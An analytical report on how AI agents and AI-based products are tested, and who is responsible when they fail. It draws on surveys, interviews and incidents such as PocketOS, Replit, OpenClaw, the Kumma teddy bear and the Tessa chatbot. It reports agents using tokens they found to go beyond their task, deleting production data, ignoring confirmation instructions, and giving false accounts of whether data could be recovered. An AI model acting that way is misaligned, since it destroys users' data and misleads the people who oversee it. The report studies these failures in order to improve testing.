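Academic methods may matter less if builders have their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. The teams stayed anonymous, so they could describe practices that companies usually keep private.

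Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live product, and A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions and the team compares the results. These methods test the integrated product, with its real tools and data, but users may encounter faults before the team does. Some faults also won't show up in user feedback, because a customer who receives two refunds, for example, has little reason to complain.

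The other five teams had built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch with answers from experts, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Several obstacles discouraged other teams from doing the same:

- Regulated fields offer little public data, and collecting and labelling it could take months.
- One team's clients each had their own tools and local ways of speaking, so no standard benchmark would fit them all.
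- A team with an insurance agent learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

Coding agents are an exception, because a team can run the code and see whether it works.

In the survey, 74% of respondents used people to check whether the agent's output was correct, 52% used another AI model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share using human checks could be anywhere from under 60% to over 85%. The 74% also combines experts who help test an agent during development with experts who approve its actions once it is in use. An expert approving actions may catch a bad refund, but this gives the builder limited evidence about how the agent will handle later ones.

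The interviews are evidence that builders don't simply trust the provider's test results. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and they generally chose a model by trying the strongest ones available on their own task. Some had learned that a newer model can break a working agent, and kept the old model running alongside the new one. These teams do not assume that a model will behave the same way in every product.

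But the teams mostly tested whether the agent did its job well. Pan and colleagues report that the teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, even though 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. For security, the teams relied on restricting what the agent could do. For example, one agent that investigates software failures can write a report for engineers but can't change the live system. Of the surveyed agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and about half serve the company's employees.

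Such limits are a sensible substitute for some testing because they reduce the possible loss, which leaves less for a test to prevent. They will protect less well as companies give agents more steps and permissions and let them serve outside customers. Seven of the 20 teams already had gaps in their testing and relied on expert reviewers while they built test sets for their own tasks.

Pan and colleagues don't offer these figures as estimates for all agents. They found participants through their own contacts, an online course and industry events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Teams that agree to discuss their methods with researchers may well be more careful than average, in which case benchmarks would be even rarer among other teams. The survey is also over a year old, and agents have become more capable since.

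### Whose job engineers think it is

A team may test for quality but not for other risks because it considers them someone else's responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants generally accepted that AI could cause harm, but they tended to think that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

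One engineer had built machine-translation demonstrations from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because he hadn't made it. He also didn't see biased translations as his problem, because he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the service, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. Another participant, asked about misuse, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels.

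A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for defence clients was closer to the finished product and felt more exposed. He worried that flaws would damage his company's reputation, and he didn't trust the Facebook platform its product depended on. He was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers. That arrangement lets an engineer concentrate, but the person who knows the software best may never see how customers use it.

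Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large systems possible, but Widder and Nafus argue that it also leads engineers to feel that it is normal to treat the effects of the whole system as outside their job.

The interviews show how a gap could arise among conscientious people, but not how often it does. They took place before today's agents existed and concerned harm in general more than testing. An engineer's beliefs may also differ from what the company does. For example, the translation engineer's client may have had a department checking for bias. Participants did believe they had more control over a system's effects when they worked closer to its final use, which suggests that application builders may accept more responsibility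 than model developers expect to bear.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites this work for the point that people take responsibility only for the components they control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that companies along the chain have few shared standards and keep few thorough records. Each company can then plausibly blame another, and the lack of records makes it hard for researchers to establish who tested what.

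### Tests that nobody publishes

The main objection to the Index's figures is that companies may run tests without disclosing them. Perplexity's audit of Comet, for example, stayed private until after the Index's cut-off date, and Pan and colleagues' interviews show that teams check their agents in ways that leave little public trace. Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish results, since a security test can reveal weaknesses to attackers and a list of failures can put off customers.

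Staufer and colleagues gave companies a chance to fill the gaps. About 23% responded in some form, and only four out of 30 gave substantive comments. Silence is weak evidence that a company had no good test results to mention, because the request may have reached the wrong person or a lawyer may have advised against replying.

An invented example shows how weak. Suppose half of all companies have tested their agents, and that 30% of those would reply in detail, compared with 10% of the others. If a company doesn't reply, the chance that it has tested falls only from 50% to 44%:

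(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.44.

The uneven disclosure is somewhat stronger evidence. Companies left 56% of the safety fields empty but only 8% of the others, and nine agents had published scores for their abilities, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the gaps. But a company would produce the same pattern if it never tested for safety, or if it tested both safety and abilities and published only the flattering results.

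The Index therefore lets the public confirm that someone tested five of the 30 agents as agents (the four with system cards, and Comet), but all 30 makers may have run such tests. The website's summary overstates the evidence when it says that 23 agents "have no third-party testing", because the paper reports only that it found no information about such testing.

Pan and colleagues' interviews make the low end unlikely if any check of the whole product counts as a test, because every team described some way of checking its product. The share is much lower under a stricter definition. Only five of the 20 teams had a benchmark they could rerun after a change, and even those benchmarks may not have covered security or faults between components. The Index covers well-known public products, while many of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey are internal tools, so neither set of figures gives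 a reliable percentage for AI products in general.

An undisclosed test can still protect users if the company fixes what it finds, but it helps much less when another company has to build on the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the business that finally uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. And some risks come from how several suppliers' technologies interact, so they may not appear until the system is in use. Publishing test results would address the first problem, but the third would remain even if every supplier had tested its own part and published everything it found.

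## Incidents with agents connected to outside tools

An incident can show what companies' tests missed. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database, and both the company and its hosting provider published detailed accounts. Four parties had some protection in place, but none of it stopped the deletion.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

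PocketOS had set Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

To do that, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and didn't know it could do anything else. The agent sent Railway one request with the token, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on.

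The backups stored with the volume disappeared too, and the newest one that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

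More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane that Sunday (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Much of the weekend's disruption therefore came from the delay in getting Crane to someone who could restore a backup.

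### Four sets of safeguards

| Party | Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model provider | Training and tests, including scenarios about deleting data volumes | It changed its own harness to curb the misuse of tokens, but PocketOS used another company's |
| Cursor, the maker of the harness | Approval of commands by default, and written rules | Users can switch approval off, and a model can break a written rule |
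| Railway, the hosting company | A 48-hour undo, and tests of its own agent | The undo didn't cover direct requests from software, and the tests covered a different agent |
| PocketOS, the customer | A separate staging environment, its own rules, and backups | The token also reached production, and the recent backups disappeared with the data |

Anthropic had tested for something close to this failure. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, some involving risky operations such as deleting data volumes. Another Claude model graded the results, and Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than the previous version.

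When Anthropic's staff used the model before its release, they also saw the other part of the PocketOS failure, in which the model used a token it had found. In one case, the model needed to submit code to GitHub, a site where developers share code, but wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system and used a token it found there that belonged to another user. In another case, it took a token for the chat service Slack from the computer it was running on and used it to post in a public channel.

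Anthropic published these findings by February 2026, more than two months before the deletion. It had found that better instructions fixed some of this behaviour in coding work, so it changed Claude Code, its own coding harness. Those changes did not help people who ran the same model in Cursor. Cursor could have read the system card and made similar changes, but it's unclear whether it did. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about the deletion from either company when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

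Some failures are also too rare for model-level tests to catch. Anthropic acknowledges this about a separate automated audit, which used around 100,000 queries to the model. An audit of that size has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs at random once in a million queries, but a widely used coding agent could soon run into it.

Cursor relies mainly on users to catch harmful commands. By default, its agent shows the user each terminal command (a typed instruction to the computer) and waits for approval, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. The deletion request was a terminal command, so with default settings someone at PocketOS should have seen it before it ran. Crane's post doesn't mention an approval prompt or the company's approval settings. PocketOS may have turned off approval, as many developers do to save time. A prompt might not have helped much, because the command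 identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and didn't mention production.

Cursor warns that an agent with automatic approval might run destructive commands without the user's knowledge. In an older version of its security page, published before the incident, Cursor said it did not consider its list of pre-approved commands a security control. But Crane quotes other Cursor documentation that advertises guardrails able to stop commands that could destroy a production environment. A customer's idea of how well Cursor protected them would have depended on which page they read.

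PocketOS had also relied on written rules, which are only text in the model's input. One rule, as the agent later quoted it, prohibited destructive commands in git, the software that tracks versions of code. The deletion went through Railway rather than git, so the rule didn't literally cover it, although any developer would have understood its purpose. Crane concluded that instructions to a model can't be the only protection and that the hosting service has to enforce limits itself.

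Cursor has since offered a mode, described in *Auto-review Run Mode*, in which a second AI model reviews any action that the user hasn't pre-approved and that Cursor can't run in isolation. The reviewer can allow the action, suggest another approach or ask the user. This might catch a deletion that a tired developer would approve. But the mode also asks the user less often, and users can give the reviewer their own instructions, so Cursor can't have tested every version of it.

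Railway protected volumes well when people deleted them the usual way, through its web dashboard. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab explains that the system checks that the person is an administrator, emails the other administrators, and waits 48 hours before destroying anything. But in the post's code, the system deletes a volume at once if the request doesn't ask for the delay. Until the week of the incident, it handled requests sent directly by software this way.

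A tester could have found this gap without an AI model by creating an empty volume, deleting it with a direct request and checking whether the deletion could be undone. Railway's engineers probably knew what would happen, since Abdelwahab writes that customers' automated scripts had long relied on requests taking effect immediately. But they wrongly assumed that whoever sent such a request had meant to.

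Soon after the deletion, Cooper replied to Crane on X, "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. The only evals described in Abdelwahab's account are for the Railway Agent, an assistant in Railway's own dashboard. Railway continuously tests it on realistic cases, and it must submit any destructive change for the user to review. These are system-level tests, but they don't cover Cursor's agent, which had a token and could send its request without going through the Railway Agent.

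Crane says that Railway kept backups of a volume on the volume itself, and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. If PocketOS had practised recovering its data without the volume, it would have found that its newest independent copy was three months old.

### The dispute over tokens

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full control because tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that "the right scope existed", but admitted that Railway hadn't made it obvious which token to pick. PocketOS's token had the broadest access available.

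Railway's *Public API* lists the types of token, and the table shows what each could have done in this case.

| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace, which can hold several projects | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project, for staging | The staging environment only | No, if the limit works as documented |
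| Project, for production | The production environment only | Apparently yes |
| OAuth, for outside apps | Whatever the user approves | Depends on what the user approved |

Crane was wrong that tokens can't be limited to one environment, but mostly right that they can't be limited to particular operations. A Railway customer, 0xsikipon, reports in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that even a project token can create, update and delete volumes, though it can't rename them.

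This weakens Railway's reply. If PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses for its live service, even the narrowest suitable token, one for production, could apparently have deleted the production database. A staging token would have prevented the deletion but probably couldn't have done the job Crane made the token for.

Railway's customers also have reasons to pick broad tokens. In the forum thread *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, an experienced user explains that a project token isn't enough to change certain service settings. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, someone whose script was failing got the answer to use an account token. In a thread that mariocodesforfun started about read-only access, another customer asks for a read-only token for more peace of mind when using AI agents.

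Railway now advises customers to choose the token with the narrowest access that still works for their task. Since the incident, it has also held all deletions for 48 hours, including those that software requests directly. This should help more than the advice, because a deletion made with too broad a token can now be reversed. The delay wouldn't help if an agent overwrote the data instead of deleting it.

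### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it generated a list of the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane presented this as a written confession, and much of the press coverage repeated it.

The model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, as a plausible continuation of its input. Here the input would have included the rules, a record of recent actions and a question from an angry user. The model could quote the rules correctly because they were in its input. Some of its statements can be checked against the record, such as the one about whether it had opened Railway's documentation. But the statement that it "guessed" describes a mental process that nobody observed, and a model can generate a fluent but false account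 of its reasons.

Someone could get better evidence by rebuilding the staging environment with a harmless practice database, the same mismatch and a similar token, then running the agent 100 times. They could then change one thing, such as the wording of the rule, and run it another 100 times. If the agent deleted the volume in eight of the first 100 runs and in none of the second, the wording probably mattered. Neither Crane nor Railway describes a test like this. Without one, the size of the risk is unknown, because this incident could have come from an agent that fails once in 20 tries or from one that fails once in 20,000.

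### Crane and his critics

Many people online blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). They have a reasonable case, because PocketOS had left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. A careful engineer would have avoided both mistakes, with or without AI.

PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes Crane's reply, in which he accepted that keeping a production key on a company computer was a mistake but compared himself to a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison is fair to Railway, since Crane had paid for its backups and they seemed to vanish along with the data. It is less fair to Cursor, which had warned customers that some of its protections could fail.

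Both sides can be right, because several precautions would each have prevented the loss. If PocketOS had stored the token elsewhere, the agent would not have had a token to use. If Railway had applied its 48-hour delay to every deletion, PocketOS could have undone the request within minutes. Railway could make that change once for all its customers, whereas each customer would have to find and remove its own stray tokens. Railway's omission therefore matters more to other customers, even if PocketOS made the more basic mistake.

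"I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News, in Leib's report. The protections he meant came from three companies, and he had no way of knowing how they would work together. He also had no obvious reason to find out, because each company described its own part as safe to use.

### Replit and a newer model

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier at Replit, an AI platform for building software. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system.

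The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He tried anyway and succeeded, as his posts in LatestLY show. According to documentation that The Stack quotes, Replit's rollback feature covers database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. A user who believed that answer might have given up on recoverable data, which is a reason not to treat an agent's account of an incident as established fact.

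Replit controlled much more of its product than any single company did in the PocketOS case, because it made the harness and ran the platform that hosted the agent and the database. It still let an agent in development reach the production database, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said "should never be possible". The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, because Masad responded to complaints about it by promising a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

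Replit's repair was easier because it owned most of the parts. Within days, it began to separate development and production databases automatically, without needing another company's agreement. In the PocketOS incident, Railway could change how it handled deletions, but not Cursor's prompts or Anthropic's training.

These incidents have continued with more capable models. A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only some of the data.

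Three deletions show that the failure recurs with different models and hosts, but not how often it happens. Developers rarely post about agents that cause no damage, and companies may not disclose deletions that they repair in time. The cases are most useful for showing which protections to test. In the two well-documented cases, an agent doing development work had access to live data, and the customer learned of this access only after the data was gone.

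### When the user joins the parts

The agent at PocketOS sent its own request to Railway. Railway prefers agents to use its connector, which has a fixed list of tools. Users sign in through a browser, choose which projects the agent can reach, and get tokens that soon expire. The fixed list limits what an agent can do through the connector, but the agent can still use a permitted tool at the wrong moment. It can also bypass the connector if the same computer holds a more powerful token, as it did at PocketOS. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

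Railway has since made the connector easier to set up. Its September update, *Changelog #0306* (2026), announced a command that connects agents using a developer's existing login for Railway's command-line tool. This may give the agent access that the developer originally arranged for themselves. The same update let people and agents restore a database to an earlier point with a typed command. The restored copy runs as a separate service and leaves the original unchanged, so a mistaken restore should do little damage.

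A developer setting up such an agent may combine a model from one company, a harness from another and connectors from several more. Many also add skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. Railway publishes skills that explain what an environment is and what to check before releasing software. These might well have helped at PocketOS, but a model can fail to follow written instructions.

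Cursor asks for approval before it connects to an outside tool and again before each use, unless the user has pre-approved that tool. Users therefore approve the parts one at a time. When they approve an email connector, they aren't told what could happen once the agent can also make payments. Ten optional tools allow more than 1,000 possible combinations. Users can also approve parts in bulk. The security company PromptArmor points out that a single installation in Cursor can add connectors, skills and rules.

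This process doesn't require the user to test the result, so the agent is likely to be untested when they give it its first real task.

### Who checks connectors and skills

Before listing an add-on, catalogues mostly check who made it and whether it contains malicious code. The official MCP Registry, a public catalogue of connectors, verifies that publishers control the account or web domain they publish under. It leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to other catalogues that build on the registry. OpenAI doesn't promise to review third-party apps for ChatGPT.

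These checks are useful. Verifying who published a connector, for example, makes it harder for an impostor to pass off a fake version of a bank's software. But Railway is a legitimate company, and its connector would have passed both an identity check and a malware scan. Neither is designed to show whether a legitimate connector behaves safely with a particular agent and the user's other tools.

A dispute over MCP itself shows how two parties can both leave out a safeguard. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that the official MCP software could run unsafe commands on a computer if an application passed it unfiltered input. Anthropic, which created the standard, regarded this as expected behaviour and held that developers should filter the input. OX Security replied that shifting responsibility to developers doesn't remove the risk, because every product built on the software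 inherits it.

Anthropic has a point, since this software is partly meant to start other programs, and only the developer knows which ones an application needs. But thousands of developers would each have to notice the danger and handle it correctly, while a safer default in the official software would protect even those who had never heard of it. Railway had the same advantage over its customers with the 48-hour delay. A developer could also reasonably have assumed that the standard's author had already dealt with the danger.

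### OpenClaw, an agent that no company sells

It is hard to find any company that could have tested OpenClaw as a finished product. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released this free, open-source personal agent in late 2025, and it became very popular in early 2026. People run it on their own computers, choose a model from one of several providers, connect it to their email and messaging apps, and add skills written by strangers.

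The model provider supplies only the model, and the volunteers who maintain OpenClaw supply a harness without a warranty. The finished agent exists only on the user's machine. The user, who may have no technical training, is its builder, deployer and customer. OpenClaw's documentation warns users that no setup is perfectly secure.

Skills were an early problem for OpenClaw. ClawHub, its public skill catalogue, at first let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish. In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills there and identified 341, about 12%, as malicious. OpenClaw then began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Its maintainers acknowledged that a scan could miss a skill whose harmful part is an instruction in ordinary language. A scan also wouldn't detect two skills that are harmless separately but cause trouble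 together.

Even a user who tests an agent first can miss a failure that appears only in real use. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, tried OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks and was happy with it. That February she connected it to her real inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. By her account, the real inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the agent's record of the conversation, and her instruction was lost.

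This is an integration fault much like the double refund. Condensing a long record is an ordinary feature, the instruction was sensible, and the agent had followed it in the practice inbox. The fault appeared only with a realistic amount of data. Yue's explanation is her own reading of what happened, but even if it is only partly right, her test differed from her real use in a way that could matter.

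An advantage of open software is that outsiders can inspect the harness, reproduce a failure and publish a correction, which they can't do with most commercial agents. But they can test only the parts that users have in common, and nobody else has Yue's combination of inbox, model and agent skills.

### Personal agents with connected accounts

Companies now sell personal agents, including OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse, to the general public. Each company provides the whole product and can test the model and harness together, but it can't test each customer's set of accounts in advance. OpenAI's terms leave the resulting risk to the user.

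A provider could cover a good part of this gap by testing agents in practice accounts. It could connect an agent to the most popular email, calendar, shopping and payment services, fill the accounts with several years of invented messages and orders, and then give it ordinary tasks. It would learn the most from testing combinations of services that can do lasting damage. To be useful to customers, the published results would have to name the services, describe what the agent could do without approval, and report which mistakes the tester managed to undo. They would also have to state how full the accounts were, because an agent that passes in a nearly empty inbox may still fail in one like Yue's.

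## Incidents with chatbots, toys and transcription tools

A chatbot or transcription tool can do harm just by giving a child, a patient or a shopkeeper wrong or dangerous information that they may have no reason to doubt. In each of these four cases, a general-purpose model or a new AI feature reached the public inside another organisation's product.

| Product | Who supplied the AI | Who made or offered the product | Testing on record before the failure | Grade of evidence |
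|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a talking teddy bear | OpenAI, with other companies' models as options | FoloToy | None known | Two |
| Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot | Cass | University researchers, Cass and the charity NEDA | Studies of an earlier version | Three |
| Nabla's medical transcription tool | OpenAI | Nabla | Some work by Nabla on errors | Two at best |
| MyCity, a chatbot for business owners | Microsoft | New York City | Unclear | Two at best |

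Grade two means no known published test of the whole product, and grade three means tests that missed the combination that failed.

### A teddy bear with an adult's chatbot

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a speaker and microphone zipped inside. In 2025 it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and its owner could switch to another company's model on a web page. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that examines toys every year, bought Kumma and three other AI toys for its November 2025 report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One of the four couldn't stay online long enough to test, and the report describes what the other three did.

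OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models. But it let toy companies build products for young children on them if the companies followed its usage policies, which require builders to "keep minors safe". OpenAI also monitored its services for violations and gave builders tools for detecting harmful content, though PIRG couldn't establish whether toy companies had to use those tools. OpenAI therefore left the job of making the Kumma bear safe to FoloToy, which gave no age range for the toy and, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

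When PIRG's researchers raised sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three toys tended to change the subject or refer them to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma also listed places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. The worst results came from conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. After a researcher introduced a sexual topic, Kumma explained it in detail and then brought up new ones.

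A careful builder could have anticipated this, because OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". A companion toy asks follow-up questions to keep a child talking, so long interactions are its normal use. FoloToy could have found the problem by having an employee talk to the bear for an hour.

Users could choose which model the bear ran on, so FoloToy had more to test. NPR (2025) listed advice on lighting matches among the findings that led up to OpenAI's action against FoloToy. But the bear gave its detailed steps for lighting a match when a researcher had selected a model made by the French company Mistral. A parent who changed that setting would have had a different product from the default one, even though it looked and sounded the same.

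PIRG also found a clear integration fault in a competing toy, a small robot called Miko 3. A child wakes it by saying "Hey Miko", which the speech recognition software sometimes transcribed as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game meant for people aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot explained how players in the game perform a dance. The chatbot gave a reasonable answer to the text it received, so a test with typed questions would not have revealed the fault. One researcher still encountered it after he had trained the robot to recognise his voice.

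Miko 3 was also protected by accident, because it retained little from one question to the next. This made it a duller companion but left little room for a conversation to drift towards adult subjects. Kumma's better memory may have contributed to its problems.

PIRG tested finished toys from the outside, so its results don't show whether Kumma's failures came mainly from the model, FoloToy's instructions or a missing filter. The adult testers acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions, and answers varied when they repeated a question. The tests therefore show what the bear could say to a persistent user, but not how often it said such things to children.

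### Suspension, audit and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November 2025, the day after publishing its report (CNN, *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM*, 2025). OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors every developer who uses its models and enforces its rules (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). The timing suggests that PIRG's report prompted the suspension, not OpenAI's own monitoring.

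FoloToy first withdrew Kumma and then, as Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports, suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. The audit was to cover the model's behaviour, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children. It took about a week, after which FoloToy put the bear back on sale and said it had strengthened its content moderation.

Reports differed on which model the bear used after it returned to sale. AFP found on FoloToy's website that Kumma now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Particle News' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* notes that journalists had also seen options for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in Kumma's settings, and that neither company had confirmed a reinstatement. A parent who had read about the suspension could not easily have learned whose model their child's bear used.

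PIRG tested the bear again that December. It no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy had changed its filters and perhaps its model within the same few weeks, so the retest couldn't show which change had worked, or whether the improvement would last if the model changed later.

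Better evidence came a year later, when PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. This was the same kind of test that the bear had originally failed, and outsiders ran it on the toy as sold.

In 2025, PIRG also obtained sexually explicit answers from the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy marketed for children as young as three. Alilo told journalists that December that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, along with directions for finding bleach, batteries and knives. A stuffed panda from GoLabs failed in similar ways, and the filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo's announcement of a review had resembled FoloToy's,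 and buyers could have learned that Alilo had less success only from a later test of the toys.

### Vetting the next toy

In March 2026 PIRG examined how model providers vet developers who might be building products for children. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" when PIRG's testers signed up, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

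R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG reports, told Futurism that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children. A provider with such a list could buy the toys and test them in conversation. Without one, it has to identify children's products from the traffic of all its customers. A developer can still lie on a form about whether a product is for children, and a truthful answer doesn't make a toy safe.

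Retailers can ask more of toy makers, because they decide what to stock. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests had shown the toys were safe. The signatories had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

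Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. It also said that sellers of AI toys must get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay welcomed the decision but complained that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The new rule will encourage testing only if approval depends on a test of the finished toy.

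Amazon removed Miko as well as the makers of the bunny and the panda, although Miko had apparently tested its product. Miko told Giella that its robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's own child-safety benchmarks, and that PIRG's 2026 report found its guardrails the most consistent. Amazon may let the brand back after approval.

Two US states have gone further than the retailers:

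- California approved a four-year ban on making or selling certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16. It starts on 1 January 2027.
- New York approved a five-year ban on certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. It starts on 22 February 2027.

Neither ban relies on toymakers to test well. Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's law, wants to use the pause to work out the right protections. A pause is defensible because the toys' effects on small children are largely unknown, and it avoids approving them against a weak standard. But legislators will face much the same question when the bans expire unless someone develops a test for long conversations, misheard commands and changes of model.

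### A tested chatbot that changed

Tessa's failure differed from Kumma's in that researchers had tested Tessa before most people heard of it. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded its development in 2018. According to Gizmodo, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University and C. Barr Taylor of Stanford guided the work. Cass, a mental-health chatbot company, operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge.

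The original Tessa could only choose from a limited set of prewritten replies. Fitzsimmons-Craft explained in WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that her team designed it this way because it thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. The researchers followed more than 700 volunteers, and the program seemed to reduce the onset of eating disorders, at least in the short term, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*. The studies also found that Tessa was "limited in understanding and responding appropriately", according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*.

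In 2022 Cass added a generative AI question-and-answer feature to Tessa, as part of what Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, called a systems upgrade. The chatbot could now write new answers and was no longer limited to the replies that specialists had written.

NEDA and Cass give different accounts of whether NEDA had agreed to the change. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says nobody told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA asked what the next one contained.

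In March 2023, NEDA told volunteers that it would close its telephone helpline and "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including Tessa. NEDA later said that the two decisions were separate. Faith Fischetti, one of the volunteers, told KFF Health News that she asked Tessa some of the questions she heard most often and got unrelated links.

In May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It offered resources on "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots.

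Many diet programmes give similar advice, and Maxwell pointed out that it might sound harmless to most listeners. The answers could easily have passed a general safety test of the model. They were dangerous because of who was likely to be asking. NEDA and the researchers understood those users far better than any supplier of a general-purpose feature.

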